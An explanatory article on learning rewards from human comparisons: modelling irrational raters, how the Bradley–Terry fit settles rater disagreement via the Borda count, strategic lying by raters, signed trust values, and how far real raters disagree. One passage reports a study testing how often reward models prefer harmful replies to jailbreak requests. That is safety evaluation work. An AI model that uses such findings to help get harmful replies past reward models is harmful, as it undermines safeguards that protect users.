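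A driving example shows how this is possible. A driver who plans well merges into the gap between two cars whether or not they like to drive fast, so merging doesn't show how much they care about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares enough about speed swerves off the road to overtake. Perfectly identifying a driver's reward from the four possibilities would have gained the program $\ln 4$, or about 1.39, units of information. It gained 0.70 from drivers who looked three steps ahead and 0.004 from those who looked seven ahead.

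The benefit depends on having a roughly correct model of the person's mistakes. When the program treated systematic mistakes as random noise, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person who takes a small reward nearby over a larger one further away seems, under that assumption, to like the two almost equally. The program often did better than it did by assuming random noise when it knew the type of irrationality but not its strength, or when it assumed a slightly different form of short-sightedness.

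Chan and colleagues studied demonstrations, so their results don't show how much a program could gain from irrational comparisons, but the same reasoning applies to B-Pref's short-sighted rater. If a designer knew that the rater gave later steps more weight, the reward model could use the same weights in its sum, and the rater's answers would no longer count as errors. The usual allowance for random answers can't correct for this, because it assumes that mistakes are equally likely in either direction.

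## What happens when raters contradict one another?

In the 2017 experiments, several contractors could work on the same run, and the reward model's training data pooled their answers without identifying who gave each one. When two raters choose different clips from the same pair, one of them may be answering at random because they are tired or have no view. One may be consistently answering in reverse, perhaps because they have mixed up the buttons or want to sabotage the training. Or both may be answering carefully but want different things from the agent.

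Suppose three raters never err and a fourth answers at random. The fourth is wrong half the time, so 12.5% of the pooled answers are wrong. If the fourth rater reverses every answer instead, 25% are wrong. By the rough rule for random errors, a reward model trained on the pool needs about 1.8 times as many answers with the random rater, and 4 times as many with the reversed one, as it would if no rater erred. But if the designer knows which rater is at fault, the reversed rater is more useful, because a program can flip that rater's answers without losing any information but can only discard the random rater's. Neither fix is suitable when groups of raters disagree because they want different things.

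### How one reward settles a disagreement

Suppose a self-driving car can go fast (A), at a moderate speed (B) or slowly (C). 60% of raters rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. Most raters therefore prefer A to both B and C, and all raters prefer B to C.

If the program asks about all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B first:

| Behaviour | Average share of raters who prefer it to another behaviour | Fitted score |
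|---|---|---|
| Fast (A) | 60% | 1.24 |
| Moderate (B) | 70% | 1.55 |
| Slow (C) | 20% | 0 |

No three scores can reproduce all of these answers. Since nobody prefers C to B, the fit pushes B far above C. It can't push A as far above C, because 40% of raters prefer C to A. So B ends up above A, and the model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. A car that maximises this reward will drive at a moderate speed. If the drift penalty is weak, even a score gap of only 0.31, as here, can greatly change a language model's answers.

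If the program shows raters only A and B, A comes first, with a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley–Terry loss weights the mismatch on each pair by how often the pair appears in the data. In this example, how often slow driving appears decides whether A or B wins, even though slow driving is nobody's first choice. A and B tie when the program shows that pair twice as often as each of the other pairs, and A leads when it shows the pair more often than that.

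In reinforcement learning, the policy determines which behaviours appear. Once the car stops driving slowly, more of the pairs compare fast clips with moderate ones, and A may overtake B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related difficulty with treating raters as voters, which is that a model's possible outputs are vast in number and change as the data come in, unlike the fixed list of candidates in an election.

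### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this result. It uses the term hidden context for anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they received. With hidden context, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that a rater prefers it to another option, as in the middle column of the table.

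Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the loss is at its minimum, a tiny change in the score $r(y)$ of any option $y$ leaves the loss unchanged. This requires

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}\right],$$

where $z$ is an option drawn as often as it appears in the data, and $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$. The left side is the Borda count, and the right side is the model's prediction of it. In the example, the model predicts that raters prefer A to B 42% of the time and A to C 78% of the time, which averages to the observed 60%. The right side grows as $r(y)$ grows, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score.

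The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every option. A robot's reward model scores a clip by adding up the rewards for its steps, and it generalises from one clip to another, so the Borda count only approximates what it learns.

It is debatable whether the Borda count settles disagreements fairly. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours options that most people find acceptable over those with strong but narrower support. Moderate driving is one of these widely acceptable options, since nobody ranks it last. Critics object that the rule favours bland options. The rule can also reject an option that wins every head-to-head contest, as fast driving does here. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), which also proves the Borda result, proposes a rule that always picks such an option when there is one.

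Developers can change the rule for combining raters' preferences without changing the loss. Many take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winning answer. The reward model then ranks options by the number of pairwise votes they win, which is two for A, one for B and none for C. This puts A, fast driving, first, but the training data no longer include the fact that 40% of raters like it least.

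Near-duplicate answers can also distort the Borda count. A language model may write the same answer in many slightly different ways, and each version counts as another opponent. The scores of the other answers then depend partly on how often the model repeated itself.

### Strength of feeling and strategic answers

Comparisons don't show how strongly each person prefers one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information gives 10 points of benefit to the 20% of users who need it and takes 1 point away from each of the others. Including it gives an average benefit of 1.2 points per user, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it.

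More comparisons can't fix this. The same paper proves that no method can always rank options by their average benefit from comparisons alone if the context stays hidden. The ranking is correct if the differences between raters behave like independent noise of the same kind for every option. The grant doesn't meet that condition because it matters far more to some users than to others.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the driving example, the raters who want fast driving could claim to prefer slow driving to moderate driving. If they all did so, the Borda counts would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and those raters would get their first choice. They would get it even if only slightly more than a third of them lied.

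In an experiment with real data, Siththaranjan and colleagues used comparisons that Anthropic had collected under two instructions. Half of the answers say which reply was more helpful, and the other half say which was less harmful. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are requests worded to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply:

| Training data | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons |
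|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per reply | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, a range of scores per reply | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling the two kinds of answers produced a compromise model that still preferred the harmful reply a quarter of the time. The model in the last row learns a distribution of scores for each reply and judges the reply by a score near the bottom of that distribution. A helpful but harmful reply has a wide distribution, so it scores badly. This method doesn't need to know which instruction each rater followed. The improvement came from using the low score, since the same model preferred the harmful reply 32.1% of the time when it used average scores.

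### Simulated raters who disagree

Experiments on robots and games have mostly simulated disagreement by corrupting answers from a single true reward. *The Human Factor* (Páez Franco, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reversed 0%, 25%, 40%, 50%, 75% or 100% of synthetic answers on three tasks: swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs. Pairs were chosen either at random or by disagreement between reward models. Reversing 25% of the answers significantly lowered performance in every case except the pendulum with pairs chosen by disagreement. On the landing task, choosing by disagreement scored better than random choice when no answers were reversed (−989 against −2,210), but worse when many were (about −30,000 against about −18,000).

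The thesis concludes that even minimal conflict quickly harms performance, but 25% was the lowest level tested above zero. Each setting had only three training runs, and the significance tests compared the last 20 evaluations of those runs, so they give little indication of how much a new run might differ. The program also reversed randomly selected answers instead of simulating groups with their own goals, so the experiment tested random errors at levels up to 50% and learning the opposite goal at higher levels.

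In *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, Xue, An and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 raters with different mixes of weaknesses from the B-Pref benchmark, including error rates between 0% and 20%. PEBBLE's score on a walking task fell from about 1,000 with a perfect rater to roughly half that with the 100 imperfect ones.

Their remedy penalises the reward model for distinguishing between situations. The model maps each observation and action to a random point in an abstract space, and the penalty pulls the distribution of these points towards the same standard bell curve for every input. The model can therefore keep only the distinctions that best explain the answers, which probably stops it from memorising odd answers. An ensemble then gives more weight to the models whose distributions differ most from the bell curve, with this difference serving as a sign of confidence.

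With this method, the walking score almost returned to the level reached with a perfect rater. On Cheetah Run, the score rose from about 200 at a penalty strength of 1 to 400 at 10 and nearly 600 at 100. The advantage over PEBBLE was larger with 100 raters than with ten. But all the raters judged by the same true reward, so Xue and colleagues show how to recover a shared goal from imperfect answers, which is easier than reconciling different goals.

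### A trust value for each rater

If the program records who gave each answer, it can learn how far to trust each person. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do this with a method called TriTrust-PBRL (TTP). It gives rater $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and predicts that they will prefer the first of two clips with probability

$$\hat P_k[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_k(R_1-R_2)}},$$

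where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted totals of the clips. Suppose the first clip's total is higher by 2. The predicted probability is 88% for a rater with a trust value of 1 and 50% for one with a trust value of 0. For a rater with a trust value of −1 it is 12%, so an answer in favour of the second clip counts as evidence for the first. TTP learns the trust values and the reward together, and keeps the largest trust value at 1 or −1.

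The formula depends only on the product of trust and reward, so changing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions the same. A good reward and its opposite therefore fit the data equally well. For example, if the program treats all the honest raters as liars, a reward for crashing fits as well as a reward for safe driving.

TTP resolves this by following the majority. It starts with a reward of zero everywhere and equal trust in all raters, so the first updates are an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, and the larger side sets the direction. Raters who agree with that direction then gain trust, and those who consistently oppose it drop below zero. Hosseini and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 200 runs per mixture, and counted a run as correct if the learned reward correlated with the true one at above 0.5:

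| Raters | Correct, starting from zero reward | Correct, starting from large random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

If the starting rewards are large and random, the trust values can settle before the raters' answers have set a direction. In a larger test with ten raters, TTP starting from zero found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, but did little better than chance when the two groups were equal in number. TTP also needs reversed raters to be consistent. When a rater reversed only some of their answers, TTP gave that rater's answers little weight and did not flip them.

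The researchers tested TTP on simulated robots with four raters, one of whom always answered in reverse. Each rater compared different pairs, so majority voting was impossible. An agent trained with TTP swept an object into a hole in about 85% of attempts, compared with 100% for one trained on the true reward. RIME, which filters suspect answers without knowing who gave them, succeeded about half as often as TTP, and PEBBLE hardly ever did. On Cheetah Run, TTP scored about 800 and RIME 570. The gaps were smaller when the fourth rater answered at random.

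The results also suggest that a reversed rater is more useful than a random one. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, TTP scored 263 with two reliable and three random raters, and 533 when a reversed rater replaced one of the random ones. The same replacement helped in three of the four mixtures that allowed this comparison.

RIME and PEBBLE were not built for reversed raters, so it is fairer to compare TTP with another method that tracks individual raters. One such method, which learns the probability that each rater reports the better clip, reached about 850 on the walking task before becoming unstable, while TTP stayed near 950. This suggests that much of TTP's advantage comes from knowing who gave each answer, and a smaller part from its particular formula.

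Signed trust could do harm when a minority of raters wants something different from the majority. Suppose each rater in the driving example compares all three pairs equally often. Whenever the learned scores put fast driving above moderate driving, the best-fitting trust value for a rater in the 40% group is negative, because their two disagreements with the majority outweigh the one agreement. TTP would then reverse all of their answers, including the preference for moderate over slow driving that everyone shares. The simulated raters followed the true reward, followed its opposite or answered at random, so the experiments did not test this case.

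### Several rewards in one model

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, used answers from real people. Their reward model has four parts, each of which scores every step of a clip. A small network looks at the whole clip and decides how much weight to give each part:

$$\hat r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{4} g_k(\sigma)\,\hat r^k_t.$$

The weights $g_k$ add up to 1. Different parts can specialise, for instance in steady movement or in forward progress. An extra term in the loss stops the network from relying on a single part.

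For six locomotion tasks, 100 online workers supplied the training data, and the policies learned from recorded behaviour. PrefMoE averaged 84.3 points on these tasks, compared with 77.4 for the same model with only one part and 67.3 for a version of RIME adapted to recorded data. Using two parts was enough for most of the improvement. With answers from ten workers, one part did about as well as four, but the gap widened as the same number of answers came from more people. On five robot-arm tasks with ten raters, the averages were nearly equal, at 74.6% and 73.4%.

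Yuan and colleagues see this as evidence that the parts capture different people's criteria. This is doubtful, because the weights depend on the clip and not on the rater, so PrefMoE makes the same prediction for two people who disagree about a pair. It still gives each clip a single total, so the Borda result applies to it as it does to an ordinary reward model. The gain may instead come from better resistance to errors. When the researchers reversed a further 30% of the answers, PrefMoE kept 88% of its score and the one-part model kept 74%.

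The paper's account of its results also needs some caution, because its text and table disagree. The text says that the one-part model narrowly won on a medium-sized maze and explains why the workers' criteria would differ less there, but the table shows PrefMoE ahead on that maze, 65.1 to 60.4.

### How far real raters disagree

In language-model data, raters often disagree. Páez Franco cites agreement rates of 72.6% among the contractors who trained InstructGPT and as low as 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. The thesis treats these figures as a sign that up to 40% of answers conflict, but two raters disagree more often than either one errs. If each rater independently errs with probability $\varepsilon$, two raters disagree with probability $2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. An agreement rate of 72.6% then implies that about 16% of answers are wrong, and 63% implies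 about 25%.

The same rates could arise without any errors. If 84% of people prefer one reply and 16% prefer the other, two randomly chosen raters will agree about 73% of the time. We can't tell which explanation is right from the agreement rate alone, but asking each rater the same question twice can help. Raters who contradict themselves probably have no firm view, while raters who consistently disagree with each other probably have different standards.

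Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for contradictions in two datasets of human scores from 0 to 100. In the first, they found 683 cases in which the same person had scored nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In the second, people scored how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 17% of the pairs of scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

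These contradictions may not cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests, but some verdicts would change whichever raters were removed, so the 13-point difference is better evidence of a systematic effect. That difference could partly be an artefact, since someone who gives almost everything a score near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. People may be more consistent when they compare two clips than when they give scores, as Christiano and colleagues found on the robot tasks.

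Many choices between texts also seem to be weakly held. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped participants' recorded preferences, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

### Average, correct or keep apart?

Researchers disagree about what to do with conflicting answers, and some argue that the drawbacks of averaging them are tolerable. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues respond to a 2025 result that RLHF can lose an exponentially large share of the achievable average benefit when users differ. They analyse a version that limits the size of the rewards, and in their subtitle they call RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". The Borda count also gives averaging some support, because it tends to find options that few people strongly oppose.

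Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should first check whether the answers express preferences. They would discard or give less weight to answers from people with no real view, and rewrite questions that different people understand differently. They acknowledge the objection that a more detailed model of errors could account for these problems, but reply that a missing opinion and an opinion that depends on wording need different treatment. They have not shown that filtering produces a better reward model. TTP goes further by reversing answers, which seems safe only with independent evidence that a rater is confused or hostile. Responses to a few questions with obvious answers could provide that evidence.

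Others want to preserve the conflict. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets a rater say that two clips are incomparable, for example because one car is faster and the other is safer. The 2017 method discarded such pairs. The new model learns a separate reward for each objective and predicts "incomparable" when the objectives favour different clips. The designer must specify the number of objectives in advance, and the loss now has more than one local minimum, so training can settle on a poor solution. The paper is theoretical, but the robot study by Torne and colleagues, in which raters compared attempts on one criterion at a time, gives practical evidence that separate rewards can work.

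Learning separate rewards for raters who disagree postpones the choice between their conflicting goals. Whether that is enough depends on how people will use the agent. If everyone has their own car, each car can learn its owner's preferred speed. But a shared bus can travel at only one speed at a time, so somebody still has to decide how much each passenger's preference counts.
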